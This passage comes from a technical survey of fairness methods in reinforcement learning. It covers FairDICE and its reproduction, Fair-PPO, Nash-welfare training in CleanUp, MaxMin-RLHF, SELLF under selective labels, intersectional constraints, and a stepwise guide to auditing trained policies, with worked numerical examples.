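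$$\max_q\ \sum_i u(V_i) \;-\; \beta \sum_{s,a} q_D(s,a)\, f\!\left(\frac{q(s,a)}{q_D(s,a)}\right).$$

Here $q$ is the new policy's occupancy measure, $q_D$ is the share of the data with each combination of state and action, and $u$ is a concave function such as the logarithm, which gives Nash welfare. $f$ is zero when $q$ and $q_D$ are equal and grows as they diverge. Increasing $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the recorded behaviour but leaves less freedom to increase welfare.

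FairDICE also learns a weight $\mu_i$ for each stakeholder. At the solution, $\mu_i = u'(V_i)$, which for Nash welfare is $1/V_i$, the same weight as in the welfare gradient. Learning these weights adds only one number per stakeholder to the optimisation. The alternative, training policies for many weightings and picking the policy with the highest welfare, becomes impractical with many stakeholders.

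Kim and colleagues use a small example to show why the penalty matters. One action gives two stakeholders returns of (1, 4), and another gives (3, 1). Nash welfare is highest when the policy takes the first action 58% of the time, for average returns of 1.83 and 2.75. The corresponding weights are 0.545 and 0.364. Both actions score 2 with these weights, so maximising the weighted sum alone does not single out the right mixture. The penalty removes this tie. If the first action makes up 70% of the data and $\beta = 1$, the best policy takes it 66% of the time. Maximising the weighted sum with the weights for this policy and the same penalty gives the same policy.

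The method was tested in a building with four rooms, where an agent starts in one room and each of the other three contains a goal. Each goal is a stakeholder that receives a reward when the agent reaches it. The data were 300 recorded attempts by an agent that moved at random. The table includes Jain's index, $(\sum_i V_i)^2 / (n \sum_i V_i^2)$, which is 1 when all returns are equal and $1/n$ when one stakeholder gets everything.

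| Policy | Total return | Jain's index | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, as in the data | 0.024 | 0.710 | −16.10 |
| Trained on the sum of returns | 0.086 | 0.500 | −17.33 |
| Trained on Nash welfare | 0.082 | 0.996 | −10.77 |

The policy trained on the sum favoured the nearest goal. The one trained on Nash welfare reached all three about equally often, and its total was only about 5% lower.

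A second test used 1,000 randomly generated decision processes, each with three goals. Policies trained on fair objectives kept a high total return over a wide range of $\beta$. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the concave function, which gives further gains less weight as a return grows. Training therefore pushes the policy less toward high returns in situations that the data hardly cover.

They also trained simulated robots to balance objectives such as speed and energy use, but the reported results came from a coding error. In those results, FairDICE matched or exceeded the Nash welfare of three existing methods, even after a search over 30 weightings for each of those methods in the two-objective tasks. The results hardly changed with $\beta$.

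### What the reproduction found

Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] FairDICE*, found the error when they tried to reproduce the experiments. In the robot tasks, FairDICE's last step should copy each recorded action in proportion to a weight $w$, which is large for actions that raise welfare. For a batch of $B$ recorded actions, it should maximise $\sum_j w_j \log \pi(a_j \mid s_j)$. Because two arrays had different shapes, the program multiplied every weight by every logarithm and computed

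$$\Bigl(\sum_j w_j\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_j \log \pi(a_j \mid s_j)\Bigr).$$

With weights of 1.8 and 0.2 and logarithms of −1 and −3, the intended result is −2.4, but the program returns $2 \times (-4) = -8$. Weights of 1 and 1 would also give −8. The program rescales the weights to average 1, so their sum is always about $B$, the number of weights, and they have no effect on which actions the policy copies. The robots had therefore learned by plain imitation (behaviour cloning). The original researchers confirmed the error in both their published and unpublished code for these tasks.

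The error also explains why $\beta$ seemed to have no effect. Adema and colleagues tested seven values of $\beta$ on 12 combinations of robot task and dataset, with ten runs each. The effect of $\beta$ was statistically significant in all 12 combinations with the corrected code, but in none with the original code.

Most values of $\beta$ made the corrected algorithm worse than behaviour cloning. A value near 0.1 often worked, but there was no clear rule for choosing $\beta$. Adema and colleagues picked the best $\beta$ for each dataset with five runs and tested it with five others. With these values, the corrected algorithm did about as well as behaviour cloning on most datasets and clearly better on one, which contained expert recordings of a running robot. Choosing $\beta$ required running the policies in the simulator, which a hospital with only past records could not do.

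Adema and colleagues suggest that behaviour cloning was hard to beat partly because the recorded policies behaved much alike despite their different weightings, so copying their average already gave a reasonable balance. Some datasets also contained expert actions with random noise added, and averaging removed much of the noise.

The error did not affect the tests with goals, where the main results held. Using the original code for those tests, Adema and colleagues confirmed that FairDICE learns a balanced policy from random behaviour. Raising $\beta$ moved policies closer to the data, and a stronger preference for equality generally made returns more equal and lowered the total. Their earlier attempt, which used a neural network, had done much worse, so the exact solver in the original experiment was important.

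The data limited how fair the policy could become. When 80% of the recorded goal visits were to one goal, Jain's index peaked at 0.7 to 0.8, compared with about 0.9 for balanced data. FairDICE still did much better than a policy trained on the sum of returns from the same unbalanced data.

In another test, a simulated government shared out benefits among 100 people in five overlapping groups. Groups that had received more in the past tended to get better options later. FairDICE came close to a hand-written fair policy when it learned from random decisions, but failed when it learned from a policy that had always favoured one group.

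Adema and colleagues also tested FairDICE on a mining game in which the policy sees only images. With three runs per setting, the best sum of the logarithms of the returns was 4.23 for Nash welfare and 4.08 for the ordinary sum, a difference that averages about 5% per objective. The method can therefore learn from images, but the fair objective helped only slightly in this test.

### A gap penalty that lowered both groups' rewards

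When several agents learn at once, each one's policy affects the rewards the others can get. *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies a game in which some agents prefer red berries and others prefer blue. Agents plant and ripen berries of their preferred colour and can obstruct their opponents. Half of the agents in each group are at a disadvantage because they can move only every second turn.

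Fair-PPO, a method by La Malfa and colleagues, penalises gaps in reward between the slower and faster agents instead of maximising a welfare objective. It adds two terms to PPO's training loss, one for the gap in rewards already collected and one for the gap in the rewards that the agents' value networks predict. The team tried weights from 0 to 1 for each term and tested every policy in 1,000 new games, but did not state how many times they trained each one.

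They used three versions of the gap. Demographic parity compares slower and faster agents in the same game. Conditional parity does the same among agents who prefer the same colour. Counterfactual fairness compares a game in which every agent is slow with an otherwise identical game in which none is. The table shows selected policies and their changes in reward relative to ordinary PPO.

| Penalty | Faster agents | Slower agents | Remaining gap |
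|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity, smallest gap | −56% | −53% | 0.23 |
| Conditional parity, one of the fairest | −57% | −54% | 0.15 and 0.14 |
| Counterfactual fairness, smallest gap | −38% | −42% | 0.25 |
| Counterfactual fairness, third-smallest gap | +5% | +18% | 0.41 |

La Malfa and colleagues emphasise that demographic disparity fell by up to 50–60% and that both groups gave up similar shares of their reward. But they define disparity as the difference between the groups' rewards, not the ratio. If both groups lose 55% of their reward, the difference falls by 55%, even though the slower agents are no better off relative to the faster ones. Under the first policy in the table, the ratio of the slower agents' reward to the faster agents' reward rose by only about 7%. Most of the improvement therefore appears to be levelling down. Any efficient welfare objective with the two groups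 as stakeholders would rank this policy below ordinary PPO.

The cause of the change is also unclear. Once a game is over, the rewards collected are fixed numbers, so the first penalty in the published formula has no gradient with respect to the network's parameters. Yet under one policy trained with only that penalty, the faster agents' reward fell by 57% and the slower agents' by 55%. Either the program applies the penalty differently from the formula, or results vary widely between training runs.

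### Seven agents and a polluted river

Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, did train several agents on a welfare objective. From a given starting state, agent $i$ maximises

$$\log V_i + \kappa \sum_{j \ne i} \log V_j,$$

where $\kappa$ sets its degree of altruism. At $\kappa=0$ each agent cares only about its own return, and at $\kappa=1$ all of them maximise the group's Nash welfare.

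The logarithm can make cooperation easier to sustain. Suppose two players each get 4 if both cooperate and 2 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. A player whose partner cooperates will also cooperate if $(1+\kappa)\log 4 \ge \log 5 + \kappa \log 1$, which requires $\kappa$ of at least about 0.16. Without the logarithms, the condition is $4 + 4\kappa \ge 5 + \kappa$, so $\kappa$ must be at least 1/3. The threshold is lower with logarithms because they give the partner's fall from 4 to 1 more weight relative to the player's own gain from 4 to 5.

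Xu and colleagues then used MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, to train seven agents in the game CleanUp. Agents in this game earn rewards only by picking apples. Apples stop growing if a nearby river becomes too polluted, and an agent cannot clean the river and pick apples at the same time. Each agent had its own neural networks and saw only its surroundings. Episodes lasted 100 steps.

When the shared objective was the sum of all agents' returns, the group collected about 40 apples per episode. Two agents picked apples, while the other five cleaned the river or did nothing. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same number of apples and rises with inequality, was near 0.8. When the objective was Nash welfare, the group collected about 120 apples, and all seven agents got similar numbers.

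Xu and colleagues attribute the low total to the difficulty of learning from the shared sum. An agent that does nothing still receives a reward whenever another agent picks an apple, so it has trouble telling whether its own actions helped. This is known as the credit assignment problem. The agents settled into fixed roles before most of them had learned to pick apples.

### Fairness or better credit assignment

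The agents trained on the sum could also have used the policies that collected 120 apples, so they failed to find the best policies for their own objective. Plain PPO failed in the same way in the lending simulator.

Nash welfare may have helped because its gradient divides each agent's advantage by that agent's return. Suppose two agents collect 20 apples each and a third collects one. If the objective is the sum of returns, every apple counts the same, but under Nash welfare an apple for the third agent counts 20 times as much as one for either of the others. Random changes in the other agents' harvests are then much less likely to hide the effect of the third agent picking an apple by chance.

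This division improves the learning signal for agents that have fallen behind and also makes the objective favour equality, so comparing Nash welfare with the sum cannot separate the two effects. The division does not help with credit assignment when all returns are equal, because it then gives every agent's rewards the same weight, as the sum does.

The tests with different levels of altruism suggest that credit assignment matters. The group with $\kappa=0.7$ collected the most apples, and the group with $\kappa=1$ did worst on total harvest and equality. If shared concern for fairness were the only reason for the improvement, $\kappa=1$ should have done best. An agent's own rewards have more influence on what it learns at $\kappa=0.7$ than at $\kappa=1$. At $\kappa=0.2$, the total harvest fell again because agents had less reason to clean the river.

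Xu and colleagues compared the sum with Nash welfare only at full altruism. Testing a version of the sum in which each agent weights other agents' apples at 0.7 would help separate the explanations. They do not state the number of independent training runs, and they acknowledge that apples grew back too quickly for seven agents to create real scarcity. When apples are plentiful, one agent can pick more without leaving much less for the others, so equality requires little sacrifice.

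They name newer multi-agent algorithms as stronger methods for training on the sum. The same four researchers adapted these methods in Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithms update the agents one after another in random order, and each update takes the earlier ones into account. This prevents mistakes such as two agents both deciding to clean the river when only one needs to. The shared objective is the $\alpha$-fair welfare of the agents' returns, so the learning signal is

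$$\sum_j \frac{A_j(s,\vec a)}{(\nu + V_j)^\alpha},$$

where $A_j$ is the advantage for agent $j$ of the group's joint action $\vec a$, $V_j$ is that agent's expected return from the start, and $\nu$ is a small constant that keeps the denominator positive.

Xu and colleagues prove that no update lowers the objective in an idealised version of the algorithm, which subtracts a penalty for changes to the policies. With seven agents, $\alpha=\nu=1$, advantages of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty's multiplier is about 557,000, which permits only tiny changes. The practical versions approximate this scheme, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to them.

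Xu and colleagues report that, in CleanUp and a second game, CommonHarvest, fair objectives led to higher total returns and fairer outcomes than the corresponding algorithms trained on the sum. Fair objectives therefore kept their advantage over a stronger method. But the new signal still divides by returns, so it is again unclear how much of the gain comes from credit assignment.

### Language models and the worst-off group

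Developers often train language models by asking people to compare pairs of answers. They train a reward model to predict these choices, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers with high predicted rewards. If people disagree, a single reward model tends to reflect the majority's preferences.

Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, introduced a max-min objective for this problem. Their method sorts the people who compare answers into groups with similar preferences and learns a reward model $r_g$ for each group. It then trains the language model to maximise the reward of the worst-off group:

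$$\max_\pi\ \min_g\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_g] - \beta\, D(\pi, \pi_0).$$

The second term limits how far the new model $\pi$ can move from the original model $\pi_0$, much as FairDICE limits departures from its data.

Suppose 80% of people prefer short answers and 20% prefer detailed ones. Short answers give the majority a reward of 1 and the minority 0, detailed answers do the reverse, and medium-length answers give both groups 0.7. The average reward is 0.8 for short answers and 0.7 for medium ones, so training on the average favours short answers. Max-min training maximises the reward of the worse-off group, so it favours medium answers. This lowers the average by 0.1 but raises the minority's reward from 0 to 0.7.

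In experiments with language models, Chakraborty and colleagues found that their method raised the minority's win rate by over 33% without worsening results for the majority. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which the trained model's answer is preferred.

It can be hard to tell which group is worst off, because standard reward models predict choices from the difference between two answers' rewards. Adding 5 to all of one group's rewards leaves every prediction unchanged, but it can change which group has the lowest reward. Designers therefore have to put the groups' rewards on a common scale before they can tell which group is worst off.

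### When fairness lowers the total

In the species, traffic and bandwidth simulators, policies trained on the average achieved a higher total than the fairer policies. In CleanUp, the fairer policies achieved the higher total because training on the sum stalled at a worse policy.

For Nash welfare, the cost has a limit that depends on how equal the resulting returns are. Let $V_i^*$ be the returns under the policy that maximises Nash welfare, and let $V_i$ be the returns under any other policy. The inequality behind Mandal and Gan's guarantee says that $\sum_i V_i/V_i^* \le n$. Multiplying each ratio by $V_i^*$, which is at most the largest of these returns, gives

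$$\sum_i V_i = \sum_i \frac{V_i}{V_i^*}\,V_i^* \le n \max_i V_i^*.$$

The share of the best total that is lost is therefore at most

$$1 - \frac{\text{average of the } V_i^*}{\text{largest } V_i^*}.$$

If maximising Nash welfare gives everyone the same return, it also gives the highest possible total. In the four-room test, a Jain's index of 0.996 means that the largest return was at most about 9% above the average. The formula then limits the loss in total return to about 8%, and the observed loss was 5%. This comparison is only approximate because FairDICE also penalises departures from the data.

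Maximizing minimum welfare can produce equal returns but a much lower total. If the only choices are returns of (1, 1) and (0.99, 100), a max-min policy picks the first and loses 98% of the possible total, while a policy that maximizes Nash welfare picks the second. Penalizing gaps between returns can lower the total even further, because a policy that gives everybody nothing has no gap.

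## Checking a trained policy and comparing it with others

An auditor checking a claim of equal opportunity needs to know how many qualified applicants the lender refused, but the lender's records do not show this because of selective labels. Suppose each of two groups has 100 qualified applicants, and the lender approves 80 in group 1 and 40 in group 2. The true gap in approval rates is 0.4. If the auditor looks only at approved applicants, the rates become 80 out of 80 and 40 out of 40, so the measured gap is zero. Valdrighi and colleagues point out that the gap measured this way is zero for every policy.

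### Filling in the missing outcomes

Lenders often predict whether refused applicants would have repaid, a practice that *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) calls "reject inference". The predictions give the auditor a number to check, but errors in them can hide a gap between groups.

Suppose the lender approves 50 applicants from group 2, 40 of them qualified, and refuses 150, 60 of them qualified. The true approval rate among qualified applicants in group 2 is then 40%, compared with 80% in group 1. If the predictor counts only 10 of the refused applicants in group 2 as qualified, that group's measured rate is 40 out of 50, or 80%. If the predictions for group 1 are correct, the measured gap is zero, although the true gap is 40 percentage points.

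The formula that Valdrighi and colleagues give for equal opportunity uses the same refusal rates $r_g$ and average prediction errors $\epsilon_g$ as their formula for qualification. If $c_g$ is the share of the whole group that counts as qualified after the predictions are added, then

$$\text{measured rate}_g = \text{true rate}_g \times \left(1 - \frac{r_g\,\epsilon_g}{c_g}\right).$$

In group 2, $r = 0.75$, $\epsilon = (10-60)/150 = -1/3$ and $c = 0.25$, so the measured rate is twice the true one. The refusal rate matters as much as the predictor, because errors about refused people barely change the measured rate if the lender refuses few people. Training can also shrink the measured gap without changing the true one, by changing whom the lender refuses until the errors happen to cancel.

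To guarantee a true gap of at most $\omega$, it is enough that

$$|\text{measured gap}| \le \frac{(1-v)\,\omega}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad \left|\frac{r_1\epsilon_1}{c_1} - \frac{r_2\epsilon_2}{c_2}\right| \le \frac{(1-v)\,\omega}{2},$$

where $v$ is the larger of the two fractions. With $\omega = 0.05$ and $v = 0.2$, each side must stay below 0.02.

The lender cannot observe $\epsilon_g$ directly, so Valdrighi and colleagues estimate it from approved applicants, giving more weight to those who resemble refused applicants. If a credit score accounts for 30% of a group's refused applicants but only 5% of its approved ones, each approved person with that score gets a weight of 6. The method requires that every kind of applicant the policy might refuse had some chance of approval earlier. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) had argued that, when the population does not change,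 a policy should not entirely neglect any part of the applicant pool.

An allowance for chance error is then added to the estimate. It grows with the weights and shrinks as approvals accumulate. The proof has a gap here because it bounds only how far the predictor overestimates refused people, but this is used as a bound on errors in both directions. An estimated error of −0.33 plus an allowance of 0.33 gives zero, so the large underestimate in the example could be counted as no error. A matching bound on underestimates would fix the proof.

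### How well the correction works

SELLF, the algorithm that Valdrighi and colleagues built on these conditions, extends PPO. After each batch of decisions, it fills in the missing outcomes and retrains the predictor on approved applicants, using the weights. It lowers the advantage when the measured gap exceeds $\omega/2$. It also penalises large weights, which encourages the policy to approve a wider range of people and so collect outcomes that would otherwise go unobserved.

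One test used a lending simulator with ten credit-score levels and limited the equal-opportunity gap to 0.05. The lender gained 0.2 from each repayment and lost 0.8 on each default. The comparison included A-PPO, ELBERT-PO and FOCOPS, which is a general method for constrained problems. The table subtracts the lender's starting cash of 1,000 from the published totals.

| Method | Outcomes available for refused applicants | True gap | Profit |
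|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | None | 0.38 | 625 |
| A-PPO | None | 0.37 | 627 |
| ELBERT-PO | None | 0.30 | 630 |
| FOCOPS | None | 0.41 | 627 |
| A-PPO | True outcomes | 0.05 | 157 |
| SELLF | Predictions | 0.03 | 246 |
| SELLF, refusing anyone with an approval probability below 25% | Predictions | 0.05 | 326 |

SELLF met the limit without seeing the true outcomes, but it earned 61% less than plain PPO. The difference appears to be 23% in the published totals because they include the starting cash.

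The large gaps of the other methods are weak evidence of their quality. Valdrighi and colleagues tuned A-PPO by choosing the most profitable setting that kept the gap among approved applicants within the limit. That gap is always zero, so the limit ruled nothing out. The results show what happens when a lender ignores selective labels, but not how A-PPO would perform with SELLF's predictor.

SELLF also had a smaller gap and a higher profit than A-PPO with true outcomes. Extra information cannot make the best available policy worse, so the difference must come from the algorithms, their tuning or chance in training. The researchers trained each method only once for this comparison, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference was due to chance.

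Results varied with the fairness measure. In a school admission simulator, SELLF reduced the qualification gap between groups to 0.12, compared with 0.15 for PPO, but no method reached 0.05. In the lending simulator, every method left a qualification gap of 0.42, including the one given the true outcomes. The groups started far apart, and lending to people likely to default would have lowered their scores.

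### Groups that overlap

A policy can be fair by race and by sex and still exclude everyone in one combination of the two. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a rule that approves all Black men and all white women, and no one else. If the four combinations are equally common, the approval rate is 50% for each race and each sex, but 0% for Black women and white men.

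| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White applicants | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Kearns and colleagues found milder violations of the same kind when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data.

Checking every combination of attributes soon becomes difficult, because $d$ yes-or-no attributes have $2^d$ combinations, or about a million for 20 attributes. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst-treated group is computationally hard in the worst case, though ordinary learning methods often find it in practice.

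Many of these groups are also small, which makes fairness hard to verify (Himmelreich, Hsu and colleagues, 2025, *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*). If a lender approves 6 of 10 qualified people in a group, the 95% confidence interval for the true approval rate is about 26% to 88%. If it approves 600 of 1,000, the interval is 57% to 63%. Ferrara (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, therefore uses a test that accounts for each group's size, instead of the usual comparison of one estimate with a threshold.

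Testing many groups can also produce false alarms. If a policy treats 1,024 groups alike, an auditor who tests each one at the 5% level should still expect about 51 alarms. Kearns and colleagues also note that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group made up of exactly the people it misjudged. The auditor should therefore define the groups in advance and retest any alarm on new data.

Missing outcomes make the problem worse. When Valdrighi and colleagues extend their conditions to more than two groups, they multiply each group's refusal rate by its error bound and limit the sum of these products. For a qualification gap of at most 0.05, the sum can be at most 0.025. The average product per group can therefore be at most 0.0125 with two groups and about 0.0008 with 32, even though smaller groups supply less data for the predictor.

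### Training with very many groups

In *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025) train a policy without listing every group. Each state belongs to some of the groups, and the reward counts towards a group's return whenever the policy acts in one of that group's states. The policy maximises total reward while keeping every group's expected return above a floor $\alpha$.

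Training is a game like the one for max-min policies, here between a learner and a regulator. In each round, the regulator puts extra weight on the rewards of the group furthest below the floor, and the learner responds with a new policy. With an extra weight of 25, a reward in that group's states counts 26 times as much as one elsewhere. The regulator needs only a method for finding the worst group, so the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. Going from 10 to 20 attributes multiplies the number of groups by 1,024 but only about doubles the number of rounds. For large problems, training is guaranteed to be efficient only if the groups have a suitable structure, as combinations of attributes do.

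A single floor works badly when groups differ greatly in size. The floor applies to each group's total reward, so Black women can never receive more in total than all Black people or all women do, and a group with a rare combination of traits may fall below the floor merely because it has few members. Eaton and colleagues allow a separate floor for each group, which designers could set according to the group's size.

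The guarantee covers a random mixture of the policies from all the rounds. As in the max-min game, an equal mixture of policies with returns of (10, 0) and (0, 10) would meet a floor of 4, although neither policy does so alone. Eaton and colleagues propose to prevent this by counting only shortfalls, as the strong measure of violation does. But their formula averages returns over the mixture before computing the shortfall, and they note that it still permits the same mixtures. Computing each policy's shortfall first would reveal the problem, because each group in the example would then have an average shortfall of 2. An auditor should test every policy in such a mixture separately.

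The experiment used a simpler method, whose proof guarantees convergence only in the limit. An agent moved around a small network whose nodes fell into three groups, with rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 per step. Without a floor on each group's average reward, the agent went to a node in the group with the highest reward and stayed there. With a floor of 0.04 per step, all three groups reached the floor within a few rounds. Even if moving between nodes took no time, this floor would cut the highest possible total reward per step from 0.3 to 0.2, and requiring equal rewards would cut it to about 0.16. The three groups did not overlap, so the experiment did not test the method on the problem that motivated it.

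### Step 1: measure gaps, totals and end states

After choosing the groups and dealing with missing outcomes, the auditor should run the policy for many episodes and record each group's rates at every step, its totals over each episode and its members' situation at the end. This catches a policy that is fair only by the measure its designers trained it on.

Each group's rate matters as well as the gap between groups. In a bail simulator, Valdrighi and colleagues found that FOCOPS had an equal-opportunity gap of zero because it refused bail to everyone.

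The auditor should also look at the end state on several dates, because the same policy can produce equality on one date and a clear gap on another. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) models a college with limited places, where attending gives people a high chance of moving up in society. If neither group has an advantage, the groups are equal on average in the long run, but chance repeatedly opens gaps between them that later fade.

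### Step 2: plot reward against violation

In an invented example, researchers compare a new training method for a lender with an older one, using a penalty weight of 10 for both. The gap is 0.04 with the new method and 0.12 with the older one, so the new method appears to remove two thirds of the gap while reducing profit by 13%. The researchers then try other weights.

| Penalty weight | New method: gap | New method: profit | Older method: gap | Older method: profit |
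|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 88 | 0.20 | 98 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 80 | 0.12 | 92 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 76 | 0.04 | 85 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 72 | 0.02 | 70 |

At a gap of 0.04, the older method earns 85 and the new one 80, but at a gap of 0.02, the older method earns 70 and the new one 76. The original comparison showed only that a weight of 10 has a stronger effect in the new method. Plotting profit against the gap for every weight reveals this error, and the slope of each curve shows how much profit would be lost by reducing the gap further.

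Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found similar reversals in safety problems. They plotted return against safety cost for 25 fixed penalty weights on eight simulated robot tasks, with ten training runs per weight. They also tested two methods that adjust the weight automatically, the standard gradient update and an update borrowed from control theory. On a task called Button, only the gradient update kept the average cost below a limit of 10. With a limit of 25, the gradient update exceeded the limit, while the control-theory update stayed within it and achieved a higher return than the best fixed weight. A researcher who tested only one limit could have recommended either update, depending on the limit. Thorough comparisons take many training runs, though, and this study needed 2,480.

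### Step 3: tune every method equally

A new method can also look better because its designers spent more effort tuning it. Suppose the researchers tried 40 combinations of learning rate and network size for the new method but kept the default settings for the older one. After the same search, the older method earns 78 instead of 70 at a gap of 0.02, and the new method loses its advantage at that gap. Researchers should give every method the same number of trials and use the same estimate of the true gap to choose each method's settings.

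Hundreds of papers on fairness in ordinary prediction had claimed to improve on a simple method that adjusts a trained model's decisions to equalise error rates. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) ran thousands of evaluations and found that applying this method to the most accurate model matched or beat every alternative they could test. They trace the earlier claims to comparisons between methods that started from different models or met the fairness rule to different degrees. They did not test decisions that change a population, but both mistakes are just as easy to make in reinforcement learning.

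### Step 4: report the spread over training runs

Two runs of the same algorithm can produce very different policies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an experiment in which Henderson and colleagues changed only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, and got learning curves that did not overlap. It also cites Agarwal and colleagues, who found that when researchers compared averages from five runs per game on a set of Atari games, a change that only added noise looked like an improvement more than half the time.

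Running one trained policy many times does not measure how much results vary between training runs. The margins of error in Valdrighi and colleagues' main comparison come from ten deployments of each policy, so they reflect chance variation in deployment but not in training.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs before averaging. It gives a steadier comparison of rewards, but it can hide unfairness. Suppose the researchers train the older lending method 12 times at a weight of 100. The gap is 0.01 in six runs, 0.02 in three and 0.12 in three. The ordinary mean is 0.04, and the interquartile mean is 0.015. If the limit is 0.05, the interquartile mean leaves out the three runs that break it. If the new method's gap is always between 0.03 and 0.05, a lender that can train only once may prefer the new method despite its lower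 profit. Researchers should report the worst run and the share of runs within the limit alongside any average.

Repeated runs catch luck but not coding errors. The mistake in FairDICE came to light only when other researchers examined and corrected the code.

### Step 5: change how people respond, then repeat

The simulator's designers decide how people react to approvals, refusals and defaults, and a policy may be fair only under those assumptions. Suppose the older lending method closes the gap by approving more people in group 2, and the new one by refusing more people in group 1. If defaults damage credit scores more than the designers assumed, the older method may leave group 2's scores further behind. If refusals do more damage than assumed, the new method may narrow the gap in scores by lowering group 1's.

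The auditor should first run the trained policies in the altered simulator without retraining them, which shows what would happen if the lender's assumptions were wrong. Retraining the policies under the new assumptions then shows whether the ranking of the methods depends on the original assumptions.

Testing every combination of assumptions would take too long, but a few assumptions may account for most of the variation in results. *FairSense* (2025) simulated lending under many configurations and measured how much each factor affected long-term fairness. The choice of lending rule explained 76% of the variation. How cautiously the bank lent, together with its interaction with the lending rule, explained about 17%. An auditor could find such factors with a small set of trial runs, then vary them more thoroughly.

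It also matters whether the policy keeps learning after deployment. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) compares learners in a simulated economy and argues that total profit and wealth gaps do not show how strongly a learner's decisions respond to changes around it. The standard reinforcement learner's sensitivity to the groups' wealth did not change after training. PeRL, a learner that accounts for how its policy changes the economy, did respond. Its response peaked higher than any other in the study when its goal was equal wealth but the economy kept reopening the gap. An auditor has to repeat the measurements for such a learner during deployment, because the policy in use may no longer be the one that passed the test.
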